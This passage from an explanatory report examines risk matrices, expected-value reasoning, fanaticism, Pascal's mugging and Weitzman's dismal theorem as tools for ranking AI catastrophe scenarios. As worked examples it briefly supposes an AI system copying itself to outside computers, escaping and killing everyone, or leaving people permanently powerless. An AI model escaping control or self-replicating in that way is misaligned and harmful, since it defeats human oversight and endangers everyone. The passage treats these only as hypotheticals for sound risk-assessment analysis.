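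In Kilian and colleagues' results, however, impact and likelihood have a slight positive correlation of about 0.16 across the 46 conditions. An arms race, for instance, scored high on both. They report negative correlations between the impact and likelihood of some related dimensions, but none as strict as Cox's straight line. A weaker negative correlation would cause fewer reversals.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The most severe infections were among the rarest (the correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81). Because the frequencies differed by about six orders of magnitude, the researchers used logarithmic categories. The matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Reversals appeared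 only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the overall trend. The matrix rated two of these "medium", with risks of 0.2 and 0.5, but rated TT virus, a real infection with a risk of at least 3, "low".

They conclude that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions rather than determine them. That seems fair for their data, but they tested only 12 infections, and the order they treated as correct depended partly on their judgement. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, which does minimal harm, a severity of 10. TT virus was so much more common that its risk came out 30 times higher. If they had judged HIV to be more than 300,000 times as bad as TT virus, instead of 10,000 times, HIV would have ranked first. Such a test can show that a matrix disagrees with a calculation, but the calculation may be wrong, and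 for a takeoff both the severity and the frequency in it would be guesses.

### Screening and communication

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept that matrices rank risks imprecisely, but argue that precision isn't their purpose. Talbot (2018) agrees that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased, but values them for getting people to discuss risks, use consistent terms and focus on the largest risks. Talbot also argues that Cox's objections apply to badly designed matrices, and that hardly anyone uses two-by-two ones.

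This is a good reply to the worked example above, which depends on very wide categories, but it doesn't answer Cox's proof about larger matrices. Screening isn't a safe use either. A planner who screens scenarios will probably drop those in the "low" cell, which have the largest products in Cox's example. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, Cox says the assumption that matrices at least help with screening isn't necessarily justified. The reviewers of the oil industry papers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they think those who recommend them should have to provide the evidence.

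Some organisations use a risk matrix without calculating scores from it. A commenter on the blog Eight to Late says that his manned spaceflight programme defines five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms, separately for each type of risk, such as propulsion system failures. A board then reviews each risk and schedules the work needed to reduce it. These specific definitions make it easier for two engineers to choose the same level. Analysts could write similar definitions for some AI failures, such as a payment system going offline, but they would struggle to be as specific about a gradual handover of decisions to AI agents.

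*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers a way to check the ratings. It proposes deriving the warning level from a forecast that gives a probability for each level of severity, so that people can later compare the warnings with what happened. The Delphi panel's answers have a similar form. The method depends on events that happen often enough to score, as storms and floods do, so it would suit AI-assisted fraud much better than a takeoff.

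### How readers understand the UK's risk matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well readers understand matrices in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Its matrices were modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country. The Register's five likelihood categories run from less than 0.2% to more than 25%, and each covers probabilities about five times as high as the one before. The five impact categories are ordinal.

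In the first experiment, 1,426 people, chosen to match the UK population by age and sex, saw two hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats:

- a standard matrix with rectangular cells
- a matrix with square cells
- a "logarithmic" matrix, whose cells get larger as likelihood and impact increase
- a short paragraph of text

They answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required comparing changes on the uneven scales, such as which risk's likelihood had fallen the most. Moving down one row always looks the same on a standard matrix, but a fall from 25% to 5% is 20 percentage points and a fall from 5% to 1% is only 4.

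The second experiment also tested labels. Some matrices number the categories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 even though the probability rises fivefold from one category to the next. Labelling them 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 instead helped people understand the matrix. Matrices with larger cells helped somewhat more than text alone, and putting the definitions on the axes rather than in a separate key may also have helped. But matrices weren't always better than text, which weakens the claim that their visual appeal makes risks easier to grasp.

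Experts may not do much better with uneven scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales. Designers of a matrix of AI scenarios need logarithmic categories to distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 10% chance, but many readers will probably underestimate the difference.

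Participants also chose whether a local council should reduce a flood's likelihood or its impact by one category at the same cost. They tended to prefer reducing the impact, and the changes to the matrix didn't affect this. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the better choice depends on how much worse each impact category is than the one below. Each likelihood category is about 5 times as likely as the one below, so reducing the impact lowers the expected loss more if each impact category is 10 times as bad as the one below, but less if it's only twice as bad. The National Risk Register's impact scale is ordinal, so it doesn't specify this ratio.

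The experiments are good evidence about labels and layout. They are weaker evidence about whether matrices improve officials' decisions, because the participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary floods.

### A score from 1 to 64

One AI developer's safety framework multiplies ordinal scores into a total from 1 to 64. Three ratings from 1 to 4 would give this range, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

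Multiplying three ratings from 1 to 4 can give only 16 different products, and they are very unevenly spread. Only 7 of the 64 combinations of ratings give a product above 32, so a threshold halfway up the scale would flag only hazards rated 3 or 4 on everything, with at least one 4. If one of the ratings is severity, a hazard with the maximum severity and a 1 on both other ratings scores 4, the same as a hazard rated 2, 2 and 1. Raising one rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, even if the hazard was on the border between the two levels and has barely changed.

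Engineers have long used a similar product in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a design. They rate severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by other ratings, including one for how hard the failure is to detect. Krisper criticises the method for rating minor annoyances and safety failures on the same severity scale, and points out that a hazard isn't less severe because someone can detect it. Detection may still prevent harm if people have time to respond. An AI company that notices a model copying itself might be able to stop it, but during a very fast takeoff the warning could come too late.

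A numerical total has an advantage over words like "severe" because outsiders can see if the company raises its threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should state their limits openly, because otherwise a company sets its acceptable risk indirectly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily examine that choice. But they want the limit expressed as a probability and a severity of harm, and a total of 24 out of 64 gives neither. Two companies could both promise to stay below 24 and accept very different chances of a disaster.

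### From ranking scenarios to allocating effort

Even a correct ranking of scenarios doesn't determine where to spend money. Wall argues that to choose the actions that reduce risk the most within a budget, a manager also needs to know how much each action would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Cox likewise says that the categories in a matrix can't be used to allocate resources effectively.

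In the earlier invented example, a fast takeoff had an expected loss of $27 billion and a failure of AI agents had one of $3 billion. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend, and that each reduction below is relative to the current chance. If the money would reduce the chance of a takeoff disaster by 1%, it would prevent an expected loss of $270 million. If it would reduce the chance of an agent failure by 20%, it would prevent $600 million. The government should therefore spend this $100 million on agent failures, even though they rank second by expected loss. Once it has bought the cheapest protection against them, the next $100 million might do more good against a takeoff.

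These estimates are hard to make for AI. The Delphi panel estimated how much "pragmatic mitigations" would reduce each risk, but not what they would cost. Nobody has reliable figures for how much a year of alignment research lowers the probability of a takeoff disaster. Planners still make such judgements whenever they set a budget, but a ranking by expected loss can make it look as if they haven't.

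The scenarios also affect each other. Stronger security at AI laboratories might reduce both theft by hostile states and the risk that an AI system copies itself to outside computers, so its benefits belong in two rows of a risk table. Other measures could reduce one risk and increase another. A government that allowed only one laboratory to build the most advanced AI could slow an arms race but would bring about centralised diffusion, which Kilian's respondents considered worse than multipolar diffusion. Someone who considered each row separately could miss both effects.

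A scenario's rank also depends on how finely analysts divide it. They could describe takeoff as one scenario with a 10% probability or as five types with 2% each. The total danger is the same, but each of the five would rank lower than the single scenario, and all five might be rated "low". Analysts can add the five expected losses to recover the total, but they can't add ratings in a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists this as a limitation of matrices, since no particular number of low risks can be defined as equal to a medium risk.

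Sometimes the best use of money is to learn more. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion failure of AI agents. The government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the probability of failure is 20%, and a two-in-three chance that it's only 2%. The overall probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.20 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.02 = 0.08$$

so the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $0.8 billion and isn't worth its cost. But suppose that a study could find out which probability is right. If it's 20%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. If it's 2%, the government does nothing, as it would have done anyway. The study is therefore worth up to $1 billion × 1/3 ≈ $333 million before the government knows what it will find.

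If the government were already certain that the probability was 8%, the expected loss would be the same but the study would be worth nothing. A single score therefore can't show planners where research would help most. To find that out, they need to ask experts how unsure they are and what evidence would change their minds.

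## How much the most extreme outcomes should count

People can accept the same estimates and still disagree about how much an unlikely but immense disaster should count. Take two invented scenarios. Scenario X, a widespread failure of AI agents, has a 20% chance of killing 1 million people. Scenario Y, a fast takeoff, has a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. If both outcomes fall in the top level of a severity scale, X ranks 40 times higher because it is 40 times as likely. By expected deaths, Y ranks 200 times higher:

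$$0.20 \times 1 \text{ million} = 200{,}000 \qquad 0.005 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 40 \text{ million}$$

A top level with no upper limit therefore works as a cap on severity, and the ranking depends on where the cap is. If only the first $C$ deaths count, and $C$ is at least 1 million, X scores 200,000 and Y scores $0.005 \times C$. The two tie when $C$ is 40 million, so X ranks first only if extinction counts as less than 40 times as bad as the loss of a million people. Anyone who uses a scale with a low top level is assuming this, though few people would defend it as a moral view.

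### The value of avoiding extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also end human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years.

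The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes this passage and puts a number on the loss. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, and each lived for about 100 years, the number of future lives would be

$$\frac{10^9 \times 10^9}{100} = 10^{16}$$

Counting these lives makes a huge difference to how unlikely Y can be and still outrank X:

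| What extinction counts as | Y ranks above X if its probability is more than |
|---|---|
| 1 million deaths (capped) | 20% |
| 8 billion deaths | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10¹⁶ lost lives | 1 in 50 billion |

Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, which allows for space settlement and minds that run on computers. He argues that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures actually give a result ten billion times larger. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which shows how far numbers this large outweigh everything else in a calculation.

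Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The size of his estimate depends mostly on these assumptions. Someone who counts only people now alive gets 8 billion lives, not 10¹⁶. With 10 million births a year, discounting future lives by just 1% a year would reduce the whole billion-year future to 10 million / 0.01 = 1 billion lives, fewer than are alive today.

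Bostrom classifies risks by severity and by scope, meaning how many people or generations they affect. Existential risks affect nearly all future generations and are "crushing", which means they cause death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A genocide is crushing but local, and a thinner ozone layer is global but endurable. An earlier version of this grid, in *Existential Risks*, had only personal, local and global scopes. Adding generations distinguishes a disaster for everyone alive from one that also affects everyone who might have lived later.

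His four classes of existential catastrophe are extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is flawed beyond repair, and the later ruin of a mature civilisation that started well. A gradual handover to AI agents could therefore count as existential if it left people permanently powerless, even if nobody died.

Bostrom derives from this a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, X matters only if it changes the probability of such a catastrophe. A million deaths could lower that probability by frightening governments into regulating AI, or raise it by starting a war. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims.

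*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok, the rule of giving existential risk exclusive priority, would make sense if likely futures were sharply divided into extremely good ones and the rest. But many actions could improve the long-term future without affecting survival. A treaty that spread the benefits of AI across all countries might do so, and under maxipok that improvement would count for nothing.

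Bengio and colleagues argue for precaution, citing surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They want developers to evaluate the risks before taking them, as scientists have done with geoengineering and with experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Their argument doesn't require an estimate of future lives, and it is easier to accept than one that depends on a 1 in 50 billion chance, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between X and Y.

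### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

If a 1 in 50 billion chance can outrank a 20% chance of a million deaths, it's hard to see what would be too unlikely to matter. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this worry with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal replies that larger promises are less believable. He might put the chance of getting back 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of getting back 20,000 much lower.

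The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain is

$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{16}} - 1 = 99 \text{ days}$$

Pascal sees no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have refused if he had kept lowering the probability as the offer grew, as he did when the offer was money. An offer ten times as large is no more attractive if it is at most a tenth as believable. But he would need a reason for his doubts to grow that fast. Such doubts are harder to justify in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger claims no magical powers. This mugger asks for a pint of beer, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday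 action affects it.

Scenario Y isn't a Pascal's mugging if only living people count. A 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to less than a millionth of an expected death. Such tiny probabilities can dominate an expected-value calculation only when the stakes are astronomical, as when extinction counts as 10¹⁶ lost lives.

Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the debate, a fanatic holds that for any guaranteed amount of moral value, some tiny chance of an enormous amount is better. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) adds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

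This is hard to avoid, though most people find it absurd. A 99% chance of losing 10,000 lives seems worse than the certain loss of 1,000, and a 98% chance of losing 100,000 seems worse still. If each step multiplies the number of lives lost by ten and lowers the probability by 1% of its value, the probability falls below 1 in a million after about 1,375 steps. If each prospect is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the certain loss of 1,000 lives.

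*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows that every theory has one of three unpleasant implications. On a "reckless" theory, a chance of a large enough payoff is better than a certain good outcome, however tiny the chance. On a "timid" theory, beyond a certain point no increase in the stakes can make up for a slight fall in probability. On the third kind of theory, A can be worse than B and B worse than C without A being worse than C.

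In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson prefers to accept fanaticism because he finds the implications of rejecting it harder to accept. People who reject it have to turn down trade-offs as attractive as the single steps above. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings can depend on remote events that their choice doesn't affect. For instance, if value has a ceiling, the value of another good life may depend on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt. Finally, they may reject a ranking of gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

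These are real drawbacks, but committees already tolerate inconsistencies, and many would accept one more rather than give the mugger their budget. The objection to fanaticism is also weaker against Y than against a 1 in 50 billion risk, because 0.5% isn't a tiny probability.

### When the analysis may be wrong

Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, and this affects both sides of the argument. Bostrom points out that an analysis giving a disaster a tiny probability may be more likely to contain a serious mistake than the disaster is to happen. Suppose that engineers calculate a 1 in a billion chance that an AI system escapes and kills everyone. If there's a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is

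$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-5}$$

The new figure is 10,000 times higher than the engineers' figure, so a reassuring calculation doesn't justify ignoring the risk. But the new figure comes almost entirely from two guesses about mistakes. Changing the 1% to 0.01% would reduce it about a hundredfold.

The benefits of a policy are equally uncertain. A regulation that is supposed to reduce extinction risk by 1 in 50 billion could easily increase it, for example by slowing careful developers more than careless ones. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

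The ranking of X and Y can stay the same despite a lot of this doubt. Y would still rank first by expected deaths even if its 0.5% were 100 times too high. Doubt matters much more when a far less likely scenario ranks first only because future lives are counted.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Extreme outcomes can also dominate the expected loss when an assessment doesn't single out a particular disaster. If losses ten times as large are always a tenth as likely, each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the expected loss. With no upper limit on losses, the total is infinite. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. Not all fat tails give an infinite expected loss, but they all make extreme losses much more likely than a bell curve does.

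Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a related result, known as the dismal theorem. It concerns the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption, not the expected loss itself. The argument has three steps:

1. Future consumption growth varies around an average, perhaps along a bell curve, but nobody knows how widely. Anyone who estimates the spread from a finite number of observations has to allow for its being much larger than it looks, and this produces a fat tail.
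2. People are risk-averse, so an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. Economists often express its value as $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is consumption and $\eta$ measures risk aversion. If $\eta = 2$, losing 99% of consumption makes an extra dollar 10,000 times as valuable.
3. In the worst part of the tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so its expected value is infinite.

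Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman draws the more modest practical conclusion that cost-benefit analysts can't safely ignore the far tail, because it may determine the answer. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes the problem. A takeoff would be a natural candidate for this reasoning, because nobody has observed one.

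Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects that an extra dollar can be extremely valuable to someone close to starvation but not infinitely so. His model uses two distributions for global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5 °C, but the chance of warming above 20 °C is 0.0045% with the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% with the fat-tailed one. In the model, warming of $T$ degrees reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its normal level. The table applies the model with $\eta = 2$ and caps the value of an extra dollar once consumption has fallen by a given amount. That value is 1 without warming.

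| Value stops rising after a fall in consumption of | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity, and with a low enough limit the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, as Pindyck argues. But the table also supports Weitzman's reply that a limit just replaces infinity with a number that depends on the limit. He sets his limit by treating society's survival like the value of a statistical life. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person, the limit is a fall in consumption of about 99%, and if it's worth 1,000 times, about 99.9%. Nobody knows which is closer, and the fat-tailed results for these two limits differ almost fivefold.

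Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the theorem holds only with a very fat tail or very strong risk aversion. He examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that their tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless $\eta$ was at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is decent evidence about wars and droughts, but little evidence about a disaster unlike any in the data. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the events that deserve attention.

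He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If no affordable programme could stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence, however terrible they are. The same would be true of a takeoff disaster that nobody could prevent.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the objections into three groups. Some critics say that an infinite value for the first extra dollar doesn't mean society should spend everything. Millner replies that this assumes society can transfer wealth to the future with certainty, and that the problem can return if the transfer is uncertain. He also finds the objections to fat tails unconvincing. He accepts the objection to infinite value, but says society must then decide how bad a catastrophe is. Surveys may not settle this, because some ways of combining people's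 preferences can make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even if no individual thinks it is.

Expected deaths can't be infinite for X and Y because only 8 billion people are alive. Infinity becomes a problem only if the analyst also counts something with no upper limit, such as future lives.

### Caps, thresholds and risk aversion

A cap can be high enough to keep Y first and still stop the mugger. If severity is capped at 1 billion deaths, Y scores 5 million and X scores 200,000, so Y ranks first by a factor of 25. No extinction risk with a probability below 1 in 5,000 could outrank X, whatever anyone claims about the future. The drawback is that a plan that reduced Y's death toll from 8 billion to 1 billion would get no credit, although it would save 7 billion people and prevent extinction.

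Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces this idea to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, Y's 0.5% would still count in full and the mugger's offer wouldn't count. But as with risk matrices, people can divide a risk into parts. If 100 AI developers each create an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction, each risk falls below the threshold, but the total is about 0.5%, the same as Y's. A regulator would have to apply the threshold to the total, and someone would have to decide which risks to include in it.

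Risk aversion increases the weight of extreme outcomes. A planner who squares the number of deaths rates Y 1.6 million times higher than X, instead of 200 times. This planner would also prefer the certain death of 500 million people to a 0.5% chance of extinction, even though the certain deaths are more than 12 times the number expected from the extinction risk. Milder risk aversion would lead to less shocking choices, but any planner who gives large disasters disproportionate weight will sometimes accept more expected deaths to avoid the worst case.

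Risk aversion also affects how much danger people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can raise economic growth to 30% a year at some risk of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.0028%, about 180 times lower than Y's. With a risk aversion of 1 or less, the planner accepts a far higher risk, because additional wealth then adds to welfare without limit. A ceiling on how good the future can be therefore makes even small extinction risks hard to justify, while a limit on how bad extinction can be makes such risks easier to justify.

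### A separate list and rules for deep uncertainty

Planners can also put irreversible outcomes on a separate list. X would go on the ordinary list and Y on the other, so nobody would need to decide how many times worse Y is than X. This keeps large, likely disasters from drawing attention away from the possibility of extinction. A permanent loss of human control could also go on the list with Y, without anyone having to estimate a death toll. But planners would still have to divide money between the lists and decide what counts as irreversible. For example, they would have to decide whether an authoritarian government that lasts 100 years counts as permanent.

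Some decision rules don't use probabilities, which may help under deep uncertainty, when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Maximin, for example, means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom objects that extinction is the worst case whatever we do, because nobody can eliminate every risk of it, so maximin implies that everyone should enjoy themselves as if extinction were about to happen.

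Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret, and the rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government can afford complete protection against X or Y but not both, and at most one of them happens.

| Choice | Regret if X happens | Regret if Y happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
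| Protect against X | 0 | 8 billion deaths | 8 billion deaths |
| Protect against Y | 1 million deaths | 0 | 1 million deaths |

Under minimax regret, the government should protect against Y. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores probabilities, so the government would make the same choice if Y's probability were 1 in a quadrillion. Pascal's regret would be one happy day if he lost his wallet for nothing, but nearly 1,000 quadrillion happy days if he refused an honest mugger, so he would hand over the wallet however little he believed the story. Minimax regret is therefore even more vulnerable to the mugger than expected value is.

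Robust decision making uses probabilities but doesn't rely on a single estimate of them. Analysts test each plan under many plausible assumptions and look for one that does reasonably well under most of them. Suppose spending the government's whole budget on one disaster would halve its probability, and spending half the budget would reduce it by 30%. Experts disagree about whether Y's probability is 0.5% or 0.001%. The table shows the expected number of deaths each plan prevents, and that number as a percentage of the best plan's.

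| Plan | If Y's probability is 0.5% | If Y's probability is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| All on X | 100,000 (0.5%) | 100,000 (100%) |
| All on Y | 20 million (100%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| Half on each | 12.06 million (60%) | 84,000 (84%) |

Splitting the budget achieves at least 60% of the best result in both cases, so it's the most robust plan by that measure. But if the higher estimate is right, it would save almost 8 million fewer lives in expectation than the best plan. Spending everything on Y would fall short by at most 60,000, so a government that counted lives instead of percentages would spend everything on Y.
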